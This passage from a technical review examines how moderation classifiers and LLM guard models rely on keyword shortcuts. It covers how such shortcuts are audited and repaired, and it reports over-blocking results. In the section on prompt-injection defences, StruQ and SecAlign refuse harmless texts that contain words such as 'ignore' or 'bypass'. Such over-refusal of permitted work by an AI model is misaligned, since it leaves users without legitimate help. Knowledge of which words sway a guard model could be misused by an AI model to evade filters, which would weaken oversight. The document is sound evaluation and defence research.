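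Three crowd workers judged whether each resulting word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table gives the share of the top 50 words they confirmed as shortcuts.

| Dataset | Important words | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurant reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

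Each step raised or maintained precision, but two thirds of the words on the final list for film reviews were still false alarms. The high figures for kitchen products come from a list that was already full of words such as "utensils" and the brand name "Pyrex". The workers judged only whether a word ought to matter and had no way to know whether the classifier relied on it. If an attribution error put an irrelevant word on the list, that word would therefore count as a success.

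A second experiment used shortcuts known in advance. The classifier had to tell biographies of surgeons from those of other physicians. The training data contained few women among the surgeons and few men among the other physicians, to encourage the classifier to use gender. Of 12 gendered words such as "she" and "mr", the method ranked six in its top ten and nine in its top 50. This is better evidence that the method finds shortcuts, though a strong, deliberate bias is easier to find than most biases.

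Both ways of narrowing the list can fail in moderation. A slur that people use on only one platform would look like a shortcut when the auditor compares platforms, much as "delicious" did. Ravuru and Srivastava raise the reverse problem. When annotators follow similar procedures, two datasets can share a bias, and a shortcut that matters in both then looks genuine. Wang and colleagues' synonym test would also leave "hotline", "helpline" and "lifeline" off the list of shortcuts if the shortcut were spread over all three, since the filter treats them alike.

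### Evidence that the filter treats as proof

Comparing sources helps little with a word such as "disgusting", which is evidence of abuse almost everywhere. The fault to look for is false global sufficiency, Nejadgholi and colleagues' term for when a classifier labels every text containing a certain concept as abusive, whatever the context. They distinguish this from a spurious correlation, where the feature is irrelevant to the label.

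Their test requires texts from both classes that contain the concept. They took 280 sentences from HateCheck, a collection of test cases for hate speech classifiers. Half describe a protected group in very negative terms, and the other half object to such descriptions. They measured each classifier's accuracy on these sentences at every threshold from 0 to 1 and subtracted the average accuracy from 1. The result was 0.40 for a classifier trained on the Jigsaw dataset, 0.41 for one trained on Civil Comments and 0.50 for one trained on TweetEval.

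These numbers are easier to interpret in another form. When the two classes are equally large, the measure equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - (\bar{s}_{\text{hateful}} - \bar{s}_{\text{harmless}})\big)$$

where the two terms in the inner brackets are the classifier's average scores for hateful and harmless sentences. A value of 0.50 means that the TweetEval classifier gave sentences that insult a group and sentences that object to the insult the same average score. The 0.40 for Jigsaw corresponds to a difference of only 0.20. The formula also exposes a weakness. A classifier that gave every hateful sentence 0.55 and every harmless one 0.45 would score 0.45, nearly as badly as TweetEval, although a threshold of 0.5 would separate them perfectly. An auditor who knows the filter's threshold should therefore also report the error rates at that threshold.

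Writing such sentences takes work, so Nejadgholi and colleagues also tried a test based on the network's activations. They filled short templates with names of groups and words for anger or disgust, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the activations for these sentences from those for random tweets. The classifier gives a direction that represents the concept the sentences express. They calculated how the abuse scores of 2,000 ordinary tweets would change if the tweets' activations moved slightly in that direction. They measured the share of tweets whose score would rise and the average rise across all the tweets, counting those whose score would not rise as zero.

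The abuse score rose for every tweet with both Jigsaw and TweetEval, so the share of tweets with a rise did not distinguish the two classifiers. The average size of the rise did, and it matched the results with the HateCheck sentences. It was 0.15 for TweetEval, compared with 0.01 for random concepts, but only 0.04 for Jigsaw, no more than for random concepts. The match was less close in a further experiment with separate emotions. For anger, the Civil Comments and TweetEval classifiers had almost the same score on the test sentences (0.35 and 0.36), although the average rises were 0.02 and 0.17. Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend their measures only for comparing classifiers, and warn that a good result doesn't mean a classifier is free of faults.

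An auditor who suspects a single word can write the pairs by hand. If a filter blocks both "You are disgusting" and "Please stop calling her disgusting", developers should train it to use the context rather than reduce the word's influence to zero.

### When the edit is at fault

An edit can change the score for reasons unrelated to the suspected word. Deleting "football" from "She ruins every football match" leaves a normal sentence, but deleting it from "I hate football" leaves a fragment, which may itself affect the score. A control edit to the same posts, such as deleting a neutral word of the same grammatical type, helps estimate such side effects. If deleting "football" lowers the score by 0.30 on average and the control lowers it by 0.08, a reasonable estimate of the word's own effect is 0.22.

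Rewriting with a language model avoids fragments but may also tidy up spelling or soften the tone. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their edits can't hold every other property of a text fixed. As a control, the auditor can ask the same model to rewrite the post while keeping "football".

Edits can also change the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 accepted edits and found that six had changed it. Six errors can be enough to exceed the cutoff for reliance, which is an average fall of 3 points. Suppose a classifier doesn't rely on the pattern, and correctly lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.1 in the six texts whose label has changed. The average fall over 100 texts is then 4.8 points, which is above the cutoff and significant at the 5% level. Errors this rare can't explain the large effects on CivilComments, but they could explain effects of 5 or 6 points. A person should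 read the edits that caused the largest changes, because a few wrong ones can push the average past the cutoff.

Besides removing the word from posts, it is useful to insert it into harmless ones. If the filter's score jumps when "See you tonight" becomes "See you at the football tonight", a change in the correct label can't explain the jump, because both posts are harmless. Adebayo and colleagues used this method to measure reliance on planted tags in images.

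Redundant words are the hardest to test. When several verified patterns occurred in the same text, Ravuru and Srivastava removed them together, and they call the result an upper limit on each pattern's contribution. The 43 points for religious keywords may therefore include the effect of an insult in the same comment. In a stricter test on CivilComments, they removed one pattern and kept the others. For BERT, nine of the ten patterns passed and interjections narrowly failed.

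The stricter test can instead miss real shortcuts. As with the filter that needs only one of five words, removing a single redundant word barely changes the score, so none of them would be flagged. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten words have 1,024. Removing the whole group and then restoring each word on its own takes only 11 edited versions for ten words, and it reveals any word that is enough by itself. Removing a group changes more of the text, so the control edit should remove the same number of words.

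## What audits of safety filters have found

Most audits of safety filters look for keyword shortcuts by counting words in training data or by running filters on harmless texts that contain suspicious words. A few also use attribution scores but don't weight each word by how much its influence differs between classes.

### Keyword bias in guard models

Tasawong and colleagues looked for shortcuts in guard models that screen prompts. To find candidate words, they calculated the local mutual information (LMI) between each word w and each label y in a guard's training data:

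$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

Here p(w, y) is the share of prompts that have both the word and the label, and the logarithm compares how common the label is among prompts containing the word with how common it is overall. In the made-up collection that took all its harmful prompts from one source, 400 of the 2,000 prompts were harmful and contained "write". Of the prompts containing "write", 89% were harmful, compared with 50% overall. The LMI of "write" for the harmful label is therefore 0.20 × ln(0.89/0.50), or about 0.115. A word that occurs in 20 harmful prompts and no harmless ones scores only 0.007, although it predicts the label perfectly. In the collection where both sources supplied both labels, "write" scores 0.

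The score favours common words. In WildGuard's training data, the five words most strongly associated with the safe label are "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can". The words associated with the harmful label include "write", "generate" and "create", but also "the", "to" and "a".

LMI and class-weighted attributions both give high scores to words that mark one class, but LMI uses the labels in the data, while attributions use the filter's own scores. LMI takes little compute and involves no attribution error, but it requires the training data, which the developers of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 keep private. Counts of words and labels also can't show whether a given model relies on a word, and they miss associations the model learned in earlier training.

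An auditor who has the training data can compare the list of words ranked by LMI with the list ranked by attribution. A word near the top of both is a good candidate for an editing test. If a word has a high LMI but a low attribution score, the filter may ignore it, or the attribution method may have missed its influence. If a word has a high attribution score but a low LMI, the score may come from the network's earlier training or from an attribution error.

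Tasawong and colleagues then tested whether two guards, WildGuard and NemoGuard, relied on these words. They took the 100 words with the highest LMI for the harmful label and combined them into meaningless strings of 1 to 100 words. Both guards generally rejected more of these strings as the number of words rose, which did not happen with strings of random vocabulary words. Words associated with the safe label led the guards to accept more harmful prompts, and this effect was larger for NemoGuard.

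Testing 100 words as a group can reveal a shortcut spread across them, but it doesn't show which words matter, and the test strings are unlike real prompts. A class-specific ranking could have identified the words that matter, since anyone can download both guards and calculate attributions.

### When the keywords change

Tasawong and colleagues also ran six guards (ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 3, two versions of Aegis, WildGuard and NemoGuard) on six datasets. They compared the words in each dataset with those in WildGuard's training data. The table gives the average share of words in harmless prompts that were among the 100 words associated with each label, along with WildGuard's results.

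| Dataset | Safe-associated words | Harmful-associated words | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | – | – |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 85.1% | 92.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 99.0% | 68.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 95.8% | 58.2% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 91.2% | 57.4% |
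| ORBench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 99.2% | 39.9% |

The audit concludes that WildGuard wrongly blocks more harmless prompts when they no longer contain the words it associates with safety. Its high precision on XSTest is consistent with this conclusion, but its precision on WildGuardTest is almost as high despite a large change in keywords. Precision is also a poor basis for comparing datasets, because it depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of harmful prompts and blocks 10% of harmless ones has a precision of 90% if half the prompts are harmful, but 51% if only a tenth are.

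False-positive rates don't have this problem. XSTest contains 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, and JailbreakBench contains 100 of each, so the rates can be calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Guard | Harmless prompts blocked, XSTest | Harmless prompts blocked, JailbreakBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard | 1.2% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 18% |
| NemoGuard | 15.2% | 26% |
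| ShieldGemma | 19.6% | 21% |

Of the four guards, WildGuard has the lowest false-positive rate on XSTest, where harmless prompts are phrased as questions, and the highest on JailbreakBench, where they are phrased as commands. All four did worse on JailbreakBench, so its harmless prompts are probably harder in other ways too, but that can't easily explain why WildGuard's rate rose so much more than the others'. WildGuard's larger increase is better evidence for a keyword shortcut than the differences in precision are.

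However, the shortcut can't fully explain WildGuard's decisions. WildGuard caught 91.5% of XSTest's harmful prompts, although they contain more safe-associated words than the harmless ones (36.2% compared with 29.4%). A classifier that relied mainly on these words would have let most of the harmful prompts through.

### Subtracting the effect of keywords

Tasawong and colleagues tried to reduce WildGuard's reliance on keywords with counterfactual inference, which needs no retraining. A program shuffles the words of a prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps the keywords. It then runs the guard on the shuffled text and subtracts part of the result from the original score:

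$$f_{\text{CFI}}(X) = f(X) - \alpha\,\lambda\, f(\text{do}(X))$$

f is the guard's raw score, do(X) is the shuffled prompt, and α sets the strength of the correction. λ depends on the proportion of keywords associated with a class. For example, if a prompt scores 2.0 for "harmful", its shuffled version scores 3.0, λ is 0.3 and α is 1, the corrected score is 1.1.

The researchers corrected for each set of keywords separately. The table shows WildGuard's average results over the six datasets.

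| Keywords corrected for | α | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 93.6% | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| Harmful-associated | 0.4 | 92.2% | 71.5% | 80.5% |
| | 0.8 | 89.1% | 73.9% | 80.8% |
| | 1.0 | 86.3% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Safe-associated | 0.4 | 94.3% | 67.8% | 78.9% |
| | 0.8 | 94.8% | 66.1% | 77.9% |
| | 1.0 | 95.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% |

At full strength, correcting for harmful-associated keywords made the guard miss 137 of every 1,000 harmful prompts instead of 64. Correcting for safe-associated keywords helped the guard catch 14 more per 1,000 but caused more false alarms. The method also runs the guard twice on every prompt.

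Counterfactual inference lowers recall partly because shuffling keeps every word, including words that are good evidence of harm, so the subtraction removes useful information along with the shortcut. Moving the threshold also trades recall for precision, and the averages don't show whether counterfactual inference does better. Tasawong and colleagues consider this method insufficient and recommend dealing with shortcuts during training.

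Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) report in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that a superficial cue can also cause guard models to misjudge the language model responses they check.

### Harmless prompts with trigger words

NotInject is a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, which is an attempt to override a language model's instructions. It has 113 prompts with one such word, 113 with two and 113 with three. *Safety Reconstructed* reports the share of these prompts that various guards blocked.

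| Guard | One trigger word | Three trigger words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.5% |
| Granite | 1.8% | 10.6% |

The paper introduces LLaDA-Guard. Granite blocked 2 prompts with one trigger word and 12 with three, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen3Guard's increase, from 0 to 4, is less certain. The prompts with three trigger words also differ from those with one in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words.

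*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes a better test for this purpose. It measures how often a model refuses prompts with three trigger words, then deletes those words and measures again. A control that deletes three ordinary words would still be useful.

Developers of recent guards report low error rates on harmless prompts that contain violent or otherwise alarming language. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* reports a false-positive rate of 4.8% on XSTest for its guard, Arbiter. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.0% for its guard, LR-Guard, in a similar test of over-blocking. These overall rates don't show which words led to the remaining errors. Attributions could help identify those words, but 4.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts is only 12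 prompts, too few to rank the words.

Some defences against prompt injection are far more sensitive. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train a language model to resist instructions hidden in the text it processes. Models trained this way can learn the same kind of shortcut as moderation classifiers. The test used 61 harmless samples containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass", some of them in texts about security.

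| Defence | Refusals, trigger word in other contexts | Refusals, trigger word in a security context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StruQ | 70–71% | 70–71% |
| SecAlign | 3.3–6.7% | 45–65% |

For instance, models trained with StruQ refused documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. A class-specific ranking would probably have found this shortcut, because "ignore" seems to push towards refusal in any context. It could easily have missed SecAlign's shortcut, which requires a trigger word together with security vocabulary. If the auditor's texts were mostly about subjects other than security, the average attribution of "ignore" would be low. To find the shortcut, the auditor would have to rank words separately for each subject, or rank pairs of words.

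### False alarms without offensive words

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, examined how many false alarms come from offensive words. They used GPT-4o as a moderation classifier, asking it whether each comment was toxic. GPT-4o-mini had sorted the harmless comments by whether they contained insults, slurs or profanity. The table is calculated from the published counts.

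| Dataset | Flagged, with offensive words | Flagged, without | Share of false alarms without offensive words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IsHate | 73% | 8% | 26% |
| SBIC | 36% | 7% | 42% |
| Civil Comments | 49% | 6% | 70% |

Offensive words made a false alarm much more likely in every dataset. But about 95% of the harmless comments in Civil Comments contained no offensive words, so most of the false alarms came from these comments despite their low error rate. The IsHate figure of 73% probably overstates the problem. IsHate's annotators labelled hate speech against protected groups, while GPT-4o was asked to judge toxicity. An insult to an individual can be toxic without being hate speech, and flagging it would count as an error.

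The researchers also compared 11 language models on Civil Comments. All 11 flagged harmless comments more often when the comments contained offensive words. Larger models tended to make fewer errors than smaller ones of the same kind.

Wang and colleagues looked for causes beyond single words by prompting three models to describe who might have written a short comment and in what situation. The scenarios for wrongly flagged comments involved debate, conspiracy and politics more often than those for correctly passed ones. The researchers stress that these scenarios don't explain the decisions, so they also tested the effect of topic directly. They put a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments, attributing the comment to an unnamed person, a politician, a Democrat or a Republican.

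| Model | Unnamed person | Politician | Democrat | Republican |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 5.6% | 6.2% | 5.7% | 6.6% |

The introduction changed the share of flagged comments by at most 1.2 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo this doubled the rate, but politics explains only a small part of the false alarms. The introduction changed both the topic and the speaker, so either could have caused the difference.

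Wang and colleagues didn't use attributions. A class-specific ranking could have found offensive words with too much influence, but it would have been little help with a comment like "Yes you are", which GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged. All three words are common in harmless comments, so none would look suspicious.

### Identity terms in commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* covers five commercial services between March and August 2024, using about five million queries. The table shows how often each service flagged harmless texts from four datasets.

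| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | SBIC | HateXplain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perspective API | 1.2% | 3.3% | 21.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 17.1% | 9.0% | 41.1% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 7.5% | 12.9% | 44.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | 16.4% | 20.4% | 32.0% | 61.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 76.8% |

These rates cover all harmless texts, not only those with identity terms. The researchers used the highest score among each service's relevant categories, which tends to raise the rates. Perspective's rate on Civil Comments may be low partly because its developer, Jigsaw, also published the dataset.

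Results for some groups were much worse. ToxiGen has 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

To isolate the effect of identity terms, the researchers replaced words for a dominant group with words for a marginalised one and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. They used 34 word pairs to make 25,738 sentence pairs from templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. For most marginalised groups, the sentences received higher hate scores than those naming the dominant group, though the difference was often small. "Gay" had one of the strongest effects, raising the score by 0.24 on average, enough to move a harmless post from 0.30 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5. Terms for Latin American and Asian people had little effect or lowered the score.

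A filter trained on the HateXplain dataset could learn to treat neutral identity terms as signs of hate speech, because 85% of the dataset's sentences containing such terms from the researchers' list were labelled hate speech. It is unclear whether any of the services were trained on similar data, because the companies disclose little about their training data.

Google's service flagged many harmless texts about Muslims, but swapping the identity term for another did not change its scores much. The researchers suggest that related words such as "Islam" may be responsible, which would mean the shortcut is spread across several words.

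The audit used SHAP to rank groups of words for each type of error, without comparing the classes. For false alarms on ToxiGen, 26 of the 50 highest-ranked groups for Google's service were identity terms, so the method found the problem without class-specific weighting. But Perspective's top five included "are" alongside "queer" and "black". Its false-positive rate corresponds to only about 47 texts, few enough that an ordinary word could rank high by chance. Class-specific weighting with a minimum count would probably have removed "are", but might also have removed rare slurs.

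A word ranking would not fully explain why the services missed hateful texts. Perspective allowed 75.4% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, many of which express contempt without slurs or familiar identity terms. Words such as "lucky" and "health" pushed scores towards "allowed", but the absence of anything the filter detected as hateful was an equally important problem.

The SHAP analysis alone took over a million queries, even though it covered only misclassified texts from two datasets. For Perspective and Microsoft's service, it took two weeks of continuous requests. Swapping words tests suspected terms with far fewer queries, so attributions are worth the extra queries mainly when nobody knows which terms to suspect.

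### Two explanation methods on one classifier

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained RoBERTa on 20,000 texts from Civil Comments and tested it on another 4,000. The model classified 94% of them correctly, but a filter that passed every comment would have been correct on 92%. The model missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones.

One audit used SHAP and integrated gradients to explain some of a content-moderation classifier's decisions. SHAP put most of the weight on a few explicit words, such as insults. In a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton that the classifier wrongly flagged, SHAP highlighted isolated words rather than the whole sentence. Integrated gradients spread the weight more widely. For a harmless comment that the classifier passed with 99.7% confidence, the highest-scoring words were "away", "war" and "to".

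Dhara and Sheth interpret this as a difference between the methods, with SHAP giving clearer explanations and integrated gradients taking more account of context. However, their published examples apply the two methods to different comments. A toxic comment with an obvious insult has more concentrated evidence than a harmless one, so the comments could account for some of the difference. Integrated gradients may also have given "to" a high score by mistake, since it performed poorly in the planted-keyword tests on BERT.

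The study didn't combine scores from many comments, although the data would have allowed it. An auditor could explain all 4,000 test comments with both methods, rank the words by how strongly they push the classifier towards "toxic", and compare the lists. If "Hillary" ranked high on both, the auditor could test the name's effect by removing it from some comments and adding it to others. A ranking based only on the 118 false alarms would be unreliable, because few words would occur often enough.

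### Moderation decisions in five countries

Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, used attributions to study decisions whose reasons nobody had published. They collected English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020, including posts censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia, and trained classifiers to predict where a post had been censored. The best classifiers had an average F1, weighted by class size, of about 93 out of 100 on the test set.

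Researchers used a classifier built on Pythia, a language model with a billion parameters, to rank the words and names with the highest Shapley values for each country. The German and French lists both included the 2018 hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. The Turkish list included a television series about the Islamic State, and the Russian list contained terms that seemed to come from gambling advertisements or spam.

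The lists are separate for each class and don't use class-specific weighting. Homogeneity weighting would have moved the Kavanaugh hearings down. It gives a weight of 0.57 to a name that is equally important for two of five countries and irrelevant to the rest, and a weight of 1 to a name that matters for only one. This weighting would help a researcher who wanted to know how the countries differ. For learning what separates censored posts from the rest, merging the five countries into one class first would be better.

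Either ranking would describe the trained classifier, not the original decisions. Some censored posts, such as "Gaia is knocking" in France, have no obvious connection to any policy. The authorities may have objected to an account, and its harmless posts disappeared along with the others. The classifier could then learn the favourite subjects of censored accounts, which is also a risk with the few prolific authors in the older Twitter dataset. If the same accounts appeared in both the training and test data, this would also inflate the score. GPT-4o, which had no training on these decisions, was right only about 53% of the time. This is consistent with the trained classifiers having learned peculiarities of the data, though they may also have learned real rules that GPT-4o didn't know.

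The Kavanaugh hearings could be a reason for censorship or merely a subject that censored accounts discussed, and class-specific weighting can't distinguish these possibilities. A better test would put all of an account's posts in either the training set or the test set, then check whether Kavanaugh's name still helps predict censorship.

### Use by companies

None of these studies describes a company using class-specific attribution rankings to check a filter it operates. This is weak evidence about what companies do, because they may audit their filters without publishing the results. *Lost in Moderation* reports that four of the five services don't disclose what type of model they use. Amazon says only that its models are based on a multilingual version of BERT. Most of the services also publish little about how their models were trained or tested for fairness.

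Jigsaw publishes more about Perspective than the other companies do about their services, including AUC scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on its own held-out data. The independent audit found an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments, but only 0.83 on ToxiGen, 0.74 on SBIC and 0.70 on HateXplain. Companies could help outside auditors by publishing results on unfamiliar datasets and the words that most often contribute to false alarms, but they may be reluctant to publish these words because people could use them to evade the filters.

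## Repairing a filter after a shortcut is found

An operator who has confirmed that a filter relies on the word "football" can change the filter's training data or training method. Some other repairs leave training unchanged, such as counterfactual inference in guard models or switching off the attention heads that pass on an actor's name. But these repairs leave the misleading association in the data, so the next version of the filter may learn it again.

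### Masking the word

The simplest repair is to replace the word with a placeholder in the training texts and retrain. The operator also has to decide whether to make the same replacement in the posts that the filter later screens. In the made-up collection where 400 of the 450 prompts containing "write" were harmful, the placeholder appears in exactly those 450 prompts, so it predicts harm as well as "write" did. If "write" is also replaced in the screened posts, the shortcut remains. Replacing the word only in the training texts avoids this, but the filter's response to "write" then depends on what the network learned about the word earlier. Deleting the word from both the training texts and the screened posts removes its direct influence but leaves some sentences broken.

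Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026, *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*) audited, repaired and re-audited a classifier that uses hospital notes to predict whether a patient will go home the day after spine surgery. The prediction should be based on the patient's condition, but a note saying "likely home tomorrow" already contains the doctors' expectation.

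1. They trained a BERT classifier for medical text, using records of 1,956 operations. In 438 cases the patient went home the next day.
2. They computed SHAP values on the training notes and ranked the words by mean absolute value.
3. They masked words that ranked high and were also on a prepared list of discharge terms, such as "discharge", "dc" and "tomorrow".
4. They retrained with the same settings and tested both classifiers on unmasked notes.
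5. They computed the attributions again. Discharge terms now had much less influence, and descriptions of the patient's state had more.

| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Brier score (mean squared error of the probabilities) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

For every 100 patients who went home the next day, the retrained classifier identified 57 instead of 68, and its false predictions of discharge fell from about 43 to 29. Raising the original classifier's threshold would also have lowered recall and raised precision, but it wouldn't have improved the Brier score. Rescaling the probabilities might have. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't mask random words as a control, so the improvement may not depend on which words they masked.

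The test notes came from the same hospital, where "home tomorrow" still predicts discharge. A repaired model therefore loses accuracy on them by giving up a cue that works there, and the test can't show whether the repair helps elsewhere. The prepared list protects legitimate medical words from masking, but it also rules out finding a shortcut that nobody expected.

### Rewriting or discarding texts

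A language model can rewrite a text so that it keeps its label but loses the cue. Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024), in *RAZOR*, do this without a list of suspected words. For each text d, their program multiplies every word's importance by a numerical code for the word's position and averages the results into a list of numbers g(d). A word counts as important if it is frequent in the text and rare in the rest of the collection. The text's shortcut score is

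$$\gamma(d) = 1 - \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{d' \in D'} \cos\big(g(d), g(d')\big)$$

where D′ contains the texts with a different label, and the cosine measures how similar two lists are. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes several new versions of the texts with the highest scores, and a second session checks that each version still fits its label. The program keeps the version with the lowest score and repeats the process.

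The tests used fact-checking and sentence-pair data, not moderation data. In the fact-checking data, claims containing "not" tended to have the label "refutes". Rewriting reduced the frequency of "no" and "not" by 36% to 40% in a sample of 500 claims. BERT's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 66.7% on a test set designed to exclude the shortcut, and from 87.9% to 88.7% on the ordinary one. The largest gain for BERT with GPT-3.5's rewrites came when it was trained on one collection of sentence pairs and tested on another, where F1 rose 5.1 points, from 62.8 to 67.9. Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci report this gain as 8.14 points, but that figure is the relative increase in percent.

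*RAZOR*'s score identifies keywords poorly, because g(d) records the importance of the word at each position but not the word itself. Replacing "football" with an equally rare word in the same place leaves the score unchanged. An operator with a confirmed list of shortcuts can skip the score and have a language model rewrite only the texts that contain a listed word. A person should check that the rewritten abuse is still abusive, since the model may soften it.

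A cruder repair is to discard some of the training texts. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) compares several ways of choosing a third of the training data to keep. The link between toxicity and trigger words was weakest among texts that were hard or ambiguous for a classifier during training. This approach needs no list of words, but it discards two thirds of the labelled texts.

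### Adding texts that break the association

Suppose a training set has 1,000 harassing and 1,000 harmless posts, and "football" occurs in 90 of the harassing ones and 10 of the harmless ones. Adding 80 harmless posts about football brings the word's frequency in the two classes to within a percentage point. Adding harassing posts without the word weakens the association far less, and it would take 8,000 of them to make a post with "football" no more likely to be harassment than a post without it. These posts are still useful because they train the filter to recognise harassment when the word is missing. If a word instead causes the filter to allow harmful posts, the operator should add harmful posts that contain it.

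The operator can collect the 80 harmless posts or create them by rewriting harassing ones. *Disarming Strategic Text* (Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) automates the second option. Several language models first have to agree on the words that make a text violate the policy. A model then rewrites only those words to comply, and a further check discards the result unless its label has changed. For example, "That idiot woman ruined the football" might become "That commentator talked too much during the football", so that "football" appears in both classes. These rewrites are meant to change the correct label, unlike the counterfactual edits that test whether a filter relies on a word.

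On advertising moderation and toxic comments, the method raised the area under the precision–recall curve by 6.3 points in the best case. This measure summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many harmful posts get through at the threshold an operator uses. The best proportion of added texts depended on the task, so an operator should try several.

The method can backfire if the language models mistake the shortcut for the violation. For example, if they mark "gay" as the offending word and rewrite it, the resulting pair of texts teaches the filter to treat "gay" as the violation. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, measured this kind of side effect. They trained BERT to detect hate speech, either on original texts alone or on an equal mixture of originals and minimally edited versions with the opposite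 label.

| Test texts | Training texts | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets with identity terms | Original | 36% | 44% |
| | Original and edited | 43% | 24% |
| HateCheck | Original | 24% | 35% |
| | Original and edited | 8% | 13% |

Training on the edited texts helped the classifier catch about 125 more of the 625 hateful tweets, but it also flagged about 60 more of the 865 harmless ones. For sexism, the share of harmless tweets flagged rose from 16% to 37%. HateCheck was the exception to this rise in false alarms, possibly because 55% of the hate-speech edits changed emotional words, so the classifier learned to pass sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Training on edits to identity terms tended to cause the most false alarms, and mixing in other kinds of edits reduced them.

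A repair should include difficult examples of both classes. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), a paper on misleading advertisements, uses a language model to generate harmless cases that look misleading and misleading cases that look harmless.

### Penalising attribution during training

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, left the texts alone and changed the quantity that training minimises. They listed 25 group identifiers, such as "muslim" and "black", that a simpler classifier had weighted heavily. They then minimised

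$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

L′ is the usual classification error, S is the list, and φ(w) is the attribution of a listed word w in text x. To calculate φ, the program masks the word, records the change in the raw score, and averages this change over many versions of the text in which a language model has replaced the neighbouring words. The penalty therefore targets the effect the word has regardless of its surroundings, so the classifier can still react to "black" in a hateful phrase. A larger α makes the penalty stronger.

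The researchers trained the classifiers on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They also tested them on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the identifiers, treating every article as harmless. The rates below are calculated from the published averages over ten training runs, and those for harmless Gab posts are approximate.

| Training | Hateful Gab posts missed | Harmless Gab posts flagged | News articles flagged |
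| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 33% | 9% | 22% |
| Identifiers removed from all texts | 40% | 9% | 10% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 31% | 9% | 17% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 31% | 12% | 10% |

Removing the words more than halved the false alarms on news, but the classifier missed more hate speech. The strong penalty reduced false alarms on news just as much without causing the classifier to miss more hate speech, though the classifier flagged more harmless Gab posts.

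Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, confirmed only part of this. On the Gab data, the weak penalty again reduced both misses, from 42% to 34%, and false alarms on news, from 30% to 25%. But removing the words cut false alarms on news to 16% and raised misses by only 2 points, so removal looked better than in the original study. On posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the strong penalty had lowered false alarms on news from 7.7% to 4.6% in the original study. In the reproduction they rose from 8.1% to 9.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

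A deeper problem is that a penalty on one layer's attributions can change that layer while earlier layers go on using much the same words. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) found this in sentiment classifiers trained to give high attributions to words that people had marked as evidence. When the penalty used attention in the network's last layer, agreement between that attention and the marked words rose from 36 to 79 on a scale of 0 to 100. Agreement stayed at 58 when measured with an attribution method that follows information through all the layers. Forcing a low penalty on a measure that covers all the layers did change the other attributions, but F1 on held-out sentences fell from 94.4 to 91.1.

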